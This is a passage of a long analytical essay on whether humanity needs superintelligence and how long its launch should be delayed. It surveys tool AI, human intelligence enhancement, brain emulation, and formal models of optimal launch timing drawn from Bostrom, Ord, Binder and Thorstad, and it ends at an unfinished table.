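Aguirre wants humanity to refrain from building its replacement "at least for a while". He accepts that people may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once they understand the science and have institutions that can cope. If AGI has an enormous benefit that tools can't provide, he argues, people can wait and still get it later, whereas they may not survive a rushed launch. This is a good argument for delay on an impersonal view, but it doesn't show that tools are enough. He adds that almost everyone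 would still enjoy the benefits, but that holds for people now alive only if the wait is short compared with a human lifetime.

### Narrow and general systems in science

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that specialised AI can do great science. Two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists find it very useful even though it can't plan a research programme or explain its results to policymakers.

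In the most striking announcements of autumn 2026, AI systems do much more of the reasoning. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how much new mathematics there is until mathematicians have checked them and decided which results matter.

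In September Anthropic said that Claude, its general-purpose model, had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it shared its findings with Claude. If the group supplied the main ideas, Claude acted much like the powerful assistant to experts that Aguirre wants AI to be. If Claude supplied them, the case suggests that a tool limited to assisting people would miss some discoveries.

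These cases are too few, and two of them too new, to show whether most scientific gains now come from narrow or general systems. But they make it doubtful that narrow systems alone could deliver everything people hope for from AI. Aguirre's plan doesn't rely on narrow systems alone, because he would allow a general model that works on problems people set for it. Mathematics suits this arrangement well, since people can verify a formal proof without trusting the machine that wrote it. A proposed drug still needs years of trials, so a much more intelligent system would speed up medicine less than it would mathematics.

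### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares want help from smarter humans instead. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, they write that the alignment problem looks solvable in principle but far beyond present researchers. They especially worry that people can't tell when they have solved it. Medieval alchemists wrongly believed they were close to turning lead into gold, which usually hurt only their patrons, but a researcher who made the same mistake about a superintelligence could kill everyone.

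Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people one or two steps more intelligent than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting an idea to work merely because it sounds clever. They call such people "pre-aligned" because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares take the danger of a power grab seriously, so they would choose visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in well-designed institutions.

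The purpose of this plan is still to build aligned superintelligence, so it is mainly a safer way to get there. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the site, adds that many very intelligent people would speed up science and medicine generally. Humanity could then have much of the benefit of superintelligence without building it, and would have less reason to hurry. But *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* doesn't expect enhanced people to compete with superintelligence, and calls the attempt to keep pace doomed.

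Soares's definitions leave open the possibility that enhancement could replace superintelligence altogether. His 16% estimate covers only "unboosted" humans, so it doesn't apply to a civilisation that banned superintelligent machines but kept raising human intelligence for ten thousand years. To rule this out, Soares would need a separate argument that enhanced biological minds must stop far short of what machines could achieve, which may well be true given the size of a skull and the speed of a nerve cell.

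In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce predicts that people will use narrow AI to find and correct weaknesses in their own genes, then use their improved minds to do it again, until they become superintelligent themselves. If that happened, humanity could have superintelligent minds without building a superintelligent machine.

#### Methods and timescales

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) sets the goal of creating many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. On the usual IQ scale, that is a score of 205. In a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion would reach it, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

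Benson-Tilsen thinks germline engineering will work, which means making a baby from a cell that carries many genetic variants linked to high intelligence. Scientists can already add up the small effects of such variants into a "polygenic score". He cites a score that explains a little over 12% of the differences in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. Raising a cell's score by ten standard deviations should then raise the child's expected IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

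That is less than half of his target. At the same accuracy, a gain of seven standard deviations would require raising the score by about twenty standard deviations. More accurate scores would reduce that number, as would starting from unusually gifted parents.

The calculation also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far beyond the observed range. Supporters point to chickens, which breeders have moved 40 standard deviations from their wild ancestors. In the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a reader asked why intelligence should behave like a chicken's weight rather than like running speed, which soon meets mechanical limits. The person who replied conceded that the birth canal and the brain's energy supply would limit intelligence well before an IQ of 1,700. An IQ of 205 is a much less ambitious target, but nobody has data on it either.

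The main unsolved problem is that scientists do not fully understand which chemical marks an engineered cell's DNA needs or how to produce them. These marks help to determine which genes are active, and an embryo with the wrong ones won't develop healthily. The child also can't consent, and Benson-Tilsen considers the method the most politically contentious of those he surveys.

Methods for adults avoid both the question of consent and the wait for a child to grow up, but their expected gains are smaller. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing genes in adult brain cells could add at most two or three standard deviations, partly because the periods when a young brain learns most easily have passed. Wiring distant parts of the brain together might also help, but he thinks a large effect would probably need more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000,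 and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

A critic of *New cause area* (2026), a post in favour of funding such work, points out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. If scientists took another ten years to solve the problem of chemical marks, the first enhanced researchers would start work between about 2056 and 2061. Yudkowsky and Soares think even enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment.

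*FAQ*, another advocate's post on whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic enhancement to matter, argues that nobody should be more than about 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. It notes that AI still needs far more examples than a person does to learn something, and is worse at inventing useful new concepts. METR's findings and the forecasts that followed make this argument risky to rely on. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on it. They say that enhancement can't win a race against the AI companies and that the first step is to shut those companies down, so their plan works only during a decades-long pause.

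### Copying a human brain

Mind uploading would require whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person does. Max Schons, who led a recent assessment of the field, explains in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that an emulation has to reproduce the structure that causes human behaviour, while a chatbot can reproduce the behaviour by other means.

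That assessment, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, finds that no one has yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. Faithful emulations of fruit flies, bees and other animals with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

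Mapping how neurons connect is getting much cheaper. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 billion. That price depends on a large saving that nobody has made yet. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that imaging a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million and having people check the result another $7–21 billion. The total is about $100–300 per neuron, nearly all of it for checking.

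A map is also not enough, because it doesn't show how the neurons behave. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* warns that the ability to map brains is pulling further ahead of the ability to record their activity. Benson-Tilsen adds that thinking also depends on processes in neurons that last longer than about five seconds, and that little is known about them. Estimates of when a human brain could be emulated are therefore mostly guesswork.

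Even a successful emulation might only postpone the problem. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his reasons for and against it:

- Emulations might inherit human values, and people might understand them better than an artificial mind. But a copy good enough to do a job might not be good enough to preserve someone's kindness, and some humans aren't kind.
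- Brain research might teach companies enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person, before anyone completed an emulation.
- After emulations arrived, somebody might still build superintelligence of another kind, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions.

Bostrom concludes that whole brain emulation probably makes the first transition safer but that its overall effect is unclear. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* claims that research towards emulation probably does more harm than good, even though a finished emulation would more or less be aligned AGI.

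Emulation also makes the necessity claim harder to state. Bensinger allows mind uploading in the scenario without superintelligence, but a million copies of a gifted physicist, each thinking a thousand times faster, would outperform any human research institute. Two people could describe the same future and still disagree about whether humans need superintelligence, because one counts the copies as humans and the other counts them as AI.

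### The long way

Soares uses "the long way" to mean progress by people about as intelligent as those alive now. It needs no scientific breakthrough, and Soares is optimistic about it if there are no aliens. It is also the clearest true alternative, because people could follow it without ever building superintelligence. Most people alive today would die along the way, unless ordinary medicine or brain preservation improved enough to save them.

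Falling birth rates might stop progress. If women everywhere averaged 1.5 children, and 2.1 would keep the population steady, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. Eight billion people would become about 280 million after ten generations, or roughly three hundred years. That is about the world's population in Roman times. With so few researchers, science might advance very slowly just as the problems became harder.

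But nobody can forecast birth rates three centuries ahead. Communities that have large families would make up a growing share of the population if they kept their customs, and governments would have many decades to respond. A small population could also recover later, as happened after Roman times. Population decline is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress than an end to progress.

Collapse is more dangerous because a civilisation may not recover from it, and even a small background risk adds up over centuries. People who took the slower route would have to reduce that risk themselves and prevent anyone from building superintelligence throughout.

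*Superintelligence 27* reports that Kenzi Amodei suspects Bostrom underestimates the danger of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. An AI that went on to take over the galaxy is unlikely to be the cause, because astronomers would notice it too. So the danger may come from something else, perhaps something nobody has thought of.

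This argument is ingenious but weak. Life may be very unlikely to begin, in which case we have already passed the hard step. Hanson's model also explains why we see no alien civilizations through steps that life on Earth has already passed. A reader of the summary also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then stay on its home planet.

### Whether superintelligence would deliver

The comparisons so far have been between these substitutes and a superintelligence that solves nearly everything. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* casts doubt on whether such a system is realistic, on the grounds that intelligence has many dimensions. Bats, bees and people are each good at different things, and a machine that writes fluently may lack social skills or scientific creativity.

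The chapter then poses a dilemma. A mind that excelled in every respect might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to help with urgent problems. A more limited mind would be easier to build, but it might lack the abilities those problems require. Poverty and climate change persist largely because millions of people and governments act in their own short-term interests. Any solution has to work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to the people who must carry it out, and there may be no such solution.

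The best reply is that AI has improved along many dimensions at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. The best models of early 2023 did little better than guess on difficult science questions, but two years later the best ones outscored experts with doctorates. The many dimensions of intelligence also matter less than the chapter suggests, because a superintelligence needs to surpass people only at useful work and doesn't need abilities such as a bat's navigation. Better technology can also make some political problems easier. If clean power cost a tenth as much as coal, governments would need far less persuasion to stop burning coal.

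The reply is weaker when people disagree about what they want. A cheaper power station doesn't settle who should own a river or how a country should treat animals. Vincent Conitzer, who studies cooperation between AI systems, argues that even a superintelligence willing to obey would be hard to instruct sensibly, because its makers might not know what to ask for. The sceptical chapter therefore gives good reason to doubt that superintelligence would resolve political disagreements, but much less reason to doubt that it would advance science.

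### The case for never building it

Aguirre gives a reason not to want superintelligence even if it would be safe, useful and kind, although he does not ask for a permanent ban. He thinks superhuman general-purpose AI would be a second intelligent species. It might treat humans well, but "the future would belong to it, not us". On this view, humans would lose something important even if everyone lived in comfort, because they would no longer decide what happened.

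The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* raises a similar worry about morality. Machines that behaved better than people might stop people from behaving badly, for instance from favouring their own group. Nobody should miss some lost freedoms, such as the freedom to own slaves, but the machines' restrictions might be so skilful that people would spend their lives in "a well-curated moral zoo" without noticing.

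Bostrom considers a related worry about meaning in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He imagines a world with the best possible technology, setting aside the danger of getting there. Machines do all the work, and people can change their own bodies and minds at will. A summary published by the Lifeboat Foundation describes the inhabitants as "deeply redundant". Besides not having to work, people would not need to exercise to stay fit, study to learn a language or practise to play the piano well, because a machine could give them the result directly. Robots might even look after children better than their parents did.

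He answers that much of what makes life good doesn't depend on being needed. People could still feel great pleasure, have rich experiences of beauty and truth, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes. For example, a golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that carried it there wouldn't help. Other purposes come from relationships and traditions. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't take his place.

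Bostrom's answer to the fear that life would be empty is convincing. Many retired people and most children already live well without anyone depending on their work. The answer is weaker against Aguirre, because people could have excellent games, friendships and weddings in a world where machines made every large decision. Someone who values human self-government for its own sake could agree with all of Bostrom's answer and still oppose superintelligence.

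The worry about redundancy also applies to more than superintelligence. If tool AI or a thousand years of ordinary progress produced machines that could do every chore and teach every skill instantly, people would face much the same loss of purpose. Anyone who opposes superintelligence for that reason would have to limit tools as well, and would give up many of their medical benefits. The argument from self-government applies more narrowly, since tools leave people in charge. But a permanent ban would take one of the largest decisions in history away from every later generation, including some that might be wiser and want something else. Aguirre's qualifier, "at least for a while", would leave later generations free to decide.

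## How much delay is worth if all future people count

Leaving the decision about superintelligence to later generations takes time. On an impersonal view, that delay is a loss, because stars burn in the meantime without supporting any of the people who could have lived around them. In *Astronomical Waste*, the paper that began this debate, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss but argued that it is almost never a reason to hurry.

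### From wasted stars to patience

Bostrom starts with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10¹³ stars. He cites an estimate that very advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations a second out of each star. Simulating a human brain takes at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and he thinks simulating the person's surroundings would add little. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for each second.

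For readers who doubt that software could be a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with biological humans. At 10 billion people per star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. By comparison, about two people die every second worldwide today.

Even with these numbers, reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because a delay loses only a small fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. Bostrom therefore concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The comparison is the same whether the future would hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸, because a larger future increases the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe in the same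 proportion.

The argument adds up welfare on the assumption that a life counts no less because it comes later or because many other people exist. Bostrom thinks the argument still holds if both conditions are relaxed somewhat, provided that a significant part of what matters still adds up in this way. Someone who thinks that value levels off with scale would be much less concerned about empty galaxies, but would still want civilisation to survive.

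Ten million years is the longest delay that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk could justify, not a recommended wait. A delay that left the risk unchanged would be a pure loss. Any danger created by waiting must also be subtracted from the reduction.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates more exactly how much humanity would lose by setting out late. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, some galaxies pass out of reach each year, even for a ship travelling at almost the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and humanity loses about three a year, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume. The loss comes to about 0.02% after a million years, 2% after 100 million and 20% after a billion. Slower ships could reach far fewer galaxies, but would lose about the same proportion through delay.

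On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves either humanity's chance of ever setting out or what people achieve in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. Ord (2020) had already rejected "a grand strategy of haste" for the same reason in *The precipice*. Losing 1% of the reachable universe would take about 50 million years, so Bostrom's figure of 10 million was cautious. Ord's estimate depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he warns that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

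### Reaching everything a year earlier

Progress includes gains in medicine, wealth and knowledge as well as the settling of galaxies. If progress were faster, each generation would have the medicine, wealth and knowledge of a slightly later one. Ord shows in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that whether this improves every later year depends on how the future ends.

He draws the future as a curve whose height is the value of human existence at each moment, so the area beneath it is the total value. Advancing all progress by a year moves the curve one year to the left. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because the Sun burns out, people skip a year at today's level and gain a year at the final level. If progress also brings the end a year closer, for instance by leading to a weapon that kills everyone, people still skip the year at today's level but don't gain one at the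 final level.

Suppose a year at today's level is worth 1, and humanity soon reaches a level of 10 and stays there for a million years. The future is then worth about 10 million. Reaching that level a year sooner adds 9 if the end date stays fixed, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year sooner. Now suppose humanity first faces a 20% risk of extinction. Cutting that risk to 19% raises the expected value of the future from 8 million to 8.1 million, a gain of 100,000. If the good period lasted a billion years instead, this gain would be a thousand times larger, while the gain from reaching level 10 a year sooner would still be at most 9.

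A year's delay has the opposite effects, so it loses 9 in the first case and gains 1 in the second. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord presents the argument for a wider audience without claiming that progress is bad. He objects that economists and historians rarely ask whether faster progress also brings humanity's end closer, although the answer could reverse their conclusion. If the first superintelligence would destroy humanity whenever it arrived, reaching it sooner would only shorten the time people had left.

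But a pause in AI need not delay everything else. If alignment research, biosecurity and political institutions keep improving during the pause, more of that progress will happen before AGI is launched. Ord calls this change in order "differential progress". It can change how humanity's history ends, not just when, so its value can grow with the length of the future.

Ord also allows an exception in favour of speed. If moving ahead by a year lets humanity skip that year's danger, faster progress could be valuable even when it brings humanity's end forward. On an impersonal view, this background risk is the main drawback of waiting for superintelligence.

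### The best time to launch

Bostrom credits Damon Binder with a minimal model of this trade-off, published in 2021. In the model, humanity faces a constant background risk *h* each year until it launches superintelligence, while the launch risk falls from its starting level *p₀* at a continuous rate *r*. A successful launch ends every other existential risk, and any catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, so the best launch date is the one that gives humanity the greatest chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

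The chance of surviving until year *t* is e^(−*ht*), and the launch risk in that year is *p* = *p₀*e^(−*rt*). The overall chance of success is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*)).

Waiting a little longer reduces launch risk at a rate of *rp* a year. It also exposes humanity to the background risk *h*, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *h*(1 − *p*) a year. The best time to launch is when the gain and the loss are equal:

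*rp* = *h*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

Humanity should wait if launch risk is above this threshold and launch otherwise. Bostrom describes the threshold as the point where the proportional improvement in safety equals the background risk. "Safety" here has to mean the chance of a successful launch, which grows at *rp*/(1 − *p*).

The following example is this reference's own arithmetic, with illustrative inputs rather than estimates. In it, launch risk starts at 50%. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, *r* is 0.105, and if it falls by 2%, *r* is 0.020.

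| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when the risk is | Best wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.7% | 117 years | 85% |
| 1% | 2% | 33% | 20 years | 55% |

In the first row, the first year of waiting cuts launch risk by 5 percentage points, while background risk lowers the chance of success by only about a twentieth of a point. The gains shrink as launch risk falls, and by year 38 another year of safety work removes only a tenth of a point, no more than is lost to background risk by waiting. In the last row, twenty years of waiting raises the chance of success only from 50% to 55%, because safety improves slowly while background risk stays high. The factors that determine the rate of safety progress are therefore as important as the background risk.

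Launching on the wrong date lowers the chance of success, but by much less than never considering the trade-off does. If background risk is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls by 10% a year, launching after 17 years instead of 38 still gives a 90% chance of success. If background risk is 1% a year, waiting 38 years instead of 17 lowers the chance from 77% to 68%.

Even if a safer launch is worth millions of years of delay, as *Astronomical Waste* argues, the best wait may be far shorter. Suppose the model had no background risk, and the only loss from waiting were one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe each year. With launch risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 184 years, because by then the risk would be only about two in a billion. Nobody could verify a risk that low, and research would probably stall long before reaching it.

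If research does stall and launch risk stops falling, the model implies that humanity should launch at once, even if that risk is stuck at 90%, because waiting only adds background risk. This follows from the assumption that background risk never goes away, which makes a world without superintelligence certain to perish eventually. At 0.1% a year, it would last a thousand years on average. The model therefore assumes a form of the necessity claim. Someone who expects unaided people to make themselves safe, as Soares does if there are no aliens, should let background risk *h* fall over time, and might then have good reason to wait much longer or never launch.

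#### What the background risk might be

On an impersonal view, *h* covers only existential catastrophes. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, collects some well-known estimates of their likelihood. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, both come to about 0.23% a year. With launch risk starting at 50% and falling by 10% a year, that rate would mean waiting about 30 years and launching at a risk of about 2%.

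Both estimates include the danger from AI itself. If the launch risk also includes that danger, it is counted twice, so the background risk should be lower, which makes the best wait longer. But nobody has a good way to check such figures. Ord thinks natural extinction risks are small compared with those humans have created, so we can learn little about the risk from engineered pathogens or nuclear war from the long geological record of survival.

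Preferences about time can matter more than any of this. Discounting future welfare by 1% a year simply because it comes later makes delay worse in much the same way as raising background risk by one percentage point. Ord rejects such discounting because he thinks people count equally whenever they live. For people alive today, delay is worse even without discounting, because some of them will die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

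### Whether a safe launch would end the danger

In Binder's model, a successful launch ends all other existential risks. This assumption is a strong version of the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined that civilisations on many planets gain the power to destroy themselves, and that some learn to limit it and others perish.

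Aligned superintelligence could end the dangerous period. Bostrom suggests that it could help governments foresee the consequences of large decisions, avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. But even if it is aligned, it could instead invent weapons that nobody can defend against, or leave several rival powers with much stronger armies.

Thorstad's objection is about how much it matters to reduce existential risk. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and *High risk, low reward* develops the argument further. In the simplest version, every century of human existence has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. The expected future is then worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

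Now suppose people eliminate the risk for this century but leave later centuries at 20%. They are certain to enjoy this century and can expect four more after it, so they gain exactly one century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth of five centuries, or five years of human existence. Bostrom thought the same cut would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The estimates differ so much because surviving this century is worth much less if a catastrophe will probably follow soon after.

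Thorstad shows that high extinction risk can still limit the value of reducing that risk, even if civilisation keeps growing. Suppose a century's value grows with the square of its distance from today, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred of today's. If extinction risk is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries. If the risk is 0.2% in every century, the same proportional cut is worth about 50,000. People who think the world is very dangerous therefore need a reason to expect it to become safe if they want to claim that reducing today's risk has astronomical value.

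The time of perils hypothesis supplies that reason. If the risk is 20% this century, 20% next century, and 0.01% per century after that, the expected future is worth about 6,400 centuries. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 80 centuries instead of five years. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Surviving one crisis doesn't guarantee surviving the next, so he is right that its supporters have to argue that the fall in risk will last.

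In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies to Thorstad but agrees that dealing with one risk at a time won't be enough. He thinks long-run survival requires a "real game-changer". Settling space is one candidate, since Soares expects it to protect people from almost any natural threat. But Ord, in his work on the limits of the universe, notes that wars and ideologies could spread between settlements that are still within reach of each other. Distance would protect people better against a plague or an asteroid than against a hostile superintelligence that could build its own ships.

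Thorstad's criticism changes the stakes much more than the best launch date. Suppose a yearly risk *h₁* remains after a successful launch, and each year of life afterwards is *k* times as valuable as a year before. The threshold then becomes (*h* − *h₁*/*k*)/(*h* + *r*). In the example where background risk is 0.1% and launch risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 44 years instead of 38 if superintelligence only halved the background risk and made life no better. If it left the risk unchanged but made each year ten times as valuable, the wait would be about 39 years. If superintelligence would bring neither more safety nor better lives, humanity should never launch, since launching would add risk without any benefit.

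### Whether a pausing world would be as dangerous

The example also assumes that the background risk is the same however long humanity waits. A pause of 38 years would need governments to make an agreement, inspect large computing centres and keep cooperating through many changes of leadership. A world that could do this might also control nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens better than ours does. If so, the background risk would be lower and an even longer pause would be justified.

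The pause could also raise the background risk. States might threaten war over suspected violations, or build a surveillance system that later helped a dictator take permanent control. The model should use the background risk in a world where the pause happens, which nobody can observe in advance. Assuming that today's risk would last for decades could make a pause look safer or more dangerous than it would be.

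Background risk could also change during the wait, and Bostrom expects it to rise as people develop powerful technologies other than AI. Suppose it stays at 0.1% for twenty years and then jumps to 1% because engineered pathogens have become easy to make. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it would be about 6% by then. That is above the old launch threshold of 0.9% but below the new one of 8.7%, so humanity should launch immediately, 18 years earlier than planned. Better vaccines or stricter control of pathogen research could prevent this and allow more time for alignment.

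The best launch date for humanity may not be the best one for the government or company that controls the system. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance each year that a rival will conquer or overthrow it, and cares about its own survival as much as an impersonal planner cares about humanity's. Under the formula, it would launch once the risk falls to 32%, which would take about four years. Safety research could therefore bring forward a launch that is still far too dangerous. If a breakthrough cut the risk from 50% to 30%, this government would launch at once, even though humanity as a whole should wait until the risk was below 1%.

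### Whether the surviving future would be good

All these calculations assume that the future is worth having. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption. Most people think that human lives today are typically worth living, and he expects that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could make its inhabitants' lives at least that good. But it might not do so. If the future contained more suffering than happiness, settling more galaxies would make things worse, and reducing the risk of extinction could do more harm than good.

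Humanity may survive but achieve only a small part of what it could, as MacAskill fears. Waiting could then be valuable even if it did nothing for alignment. If each year of moral and political preparation raised the value of a successful future by 0.05%, it would offset half of a 0.1% annual background risk, and the best wait in the example would rise from 38 years to about 44. An improvement of 0.1% a year would offset the whole risk for as long as the improvement continued. But a long pause would lower the future's value if it entrenched bad governments or narrowed the range of moral views.

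*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay in favour of faster AI development, challenges a different assumption, that a failed launch leaves a future worth nothing. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a dead planet, but an AI that did so would still exist and might build its own civilisation, which could spread through the galaxies in humanity's place. The essay calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" and concludes that Bostrom's argument against extinction does not apply to AI.

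This is a fair criticism of anyone who adds up all possible welfare and automatically counts an AI civilisation as zero. But it doesn't follow that the replacement would be nearly as good. The AIs might not be conscious, or they might fill the universe with something of little value. The essay calls it a confusion to assume that only biological minds can matter morally. Even if that is right, it shows only that artificial minds could have good lives, and a misaligned AI might not try to create such minds.

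In the model, the best wait depends on how valuable an AI civilisation would be compared with a successful human future. Suppose again that background risk is 0.1% and launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If an AI civilisation would be worth half as much as a successful human future, the best wait falls from 38 years to about 31. At 90%, the best wait is about 16 years, and at 99%, humanity should launch at once. So the objection removes the case for delay only if one is confident that AIs that had killed everyone would create almost as much value as humanity could have.

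The essay also questions whether anyone can predict effects over billions of years, since experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years. It argues that supporters of delay should show that waiting would permanently change the far future instead of postponing an AI-controlled world. Ord's answer, which concerns existential risks in general, is that extinction can happen soon, that people can prevent it and that nobody can recover from it. This is convincing where extinction is the issue, but less so as a defence of a pause that ends with the same companies launching the same kind of system, because the pause would have changed only the launch date.

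The essay would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. On the impersonal view, whether the second trade is worthwhile depends on background risk. If launch risk starts at 50%, the ten-year delay would raise the chance of success from 50% to 50.5% at an annual background risk of 0.1%, but lower it to about 46% at an annual risk of 1%. The essay instead rejects the trade because nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die during those ten years.

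## How much delay is worth to people alive today

The impersonal model leaves out those deaths, but on a person-affecting view they are the main harm of waiting. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued similarly in *The costs of caution* (2023) that if advanced AI can speed up medicine, delaying it means people will die who could have been saved. Bostrom's working paper on optimal timing develops this argument in a series of formal models that include only the interests of existing people.

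He uses the comparison with heart surgery to answer writers who liken building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but a patient who refuses surgery still has the disease, and 170,000 people already die every day. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, though more slowly.

### Launching now or never

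In Bostrom's simplest model, we either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. He estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without it, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

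If a launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average remaining life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

If launching superintelligence carried a 97% risk of death, each person would have about a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years. That averages out at roughly 40 years, which is what they could expect without the launch. This break-even risk would rise to 98.6% if life after the launch were also twice as good. It would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360.

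In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because the model shows only where average lifespan breaks even. The model also leaves out the option of waiting. Under his timing model, if launch risk started at 97% and fell by 10% a year, the best time to launch would be after about 16 years, when the risk was 19%.

The threshold also concerns the chance that everyone dies, which differs from the chance that the AI is misaligned. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive. On his assumptions, the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be higher still, perhaps even 100%, but only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

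### The best launch date

His timing model lets people wait while safety research reduces the launch risk. The best wait, in years, is

*t\** = (1/*r*) ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)]

where:

- *t\** is the wait that gives existing people the most years of life on average;
- *p₀* and *r* are, as in the impersonal model, the launch risk today and the continuous rate at which it falls (−ln(0.9), or 0.105, for a fall of 10% a year);
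- *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%;
- *m₁* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%;
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

Suppose launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the launch risk has fallen to about 19%.

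As in the impersonal model, the formula compares the gain from waiting one more year with the loss. At the start, safety research lowers launch risk by about 5 percentage points a year, which adds about 74 years to each person's expected life, and people also get to live through the year itself. But 2.5% of them die that year, and each loses a 50% chance of 1,400 years of life. The average loss is 17.5 years per person, so waiting is well worth it. As the risk falls, research has less of it left to remove, and those who die lose a better chance of a long life. The gain and the loss are equal when launch risk reaches (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*), which is 19% here.

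The model gives the following results for other launch dates.

| Wait | Launch risk | Share of today's people who live to see the launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
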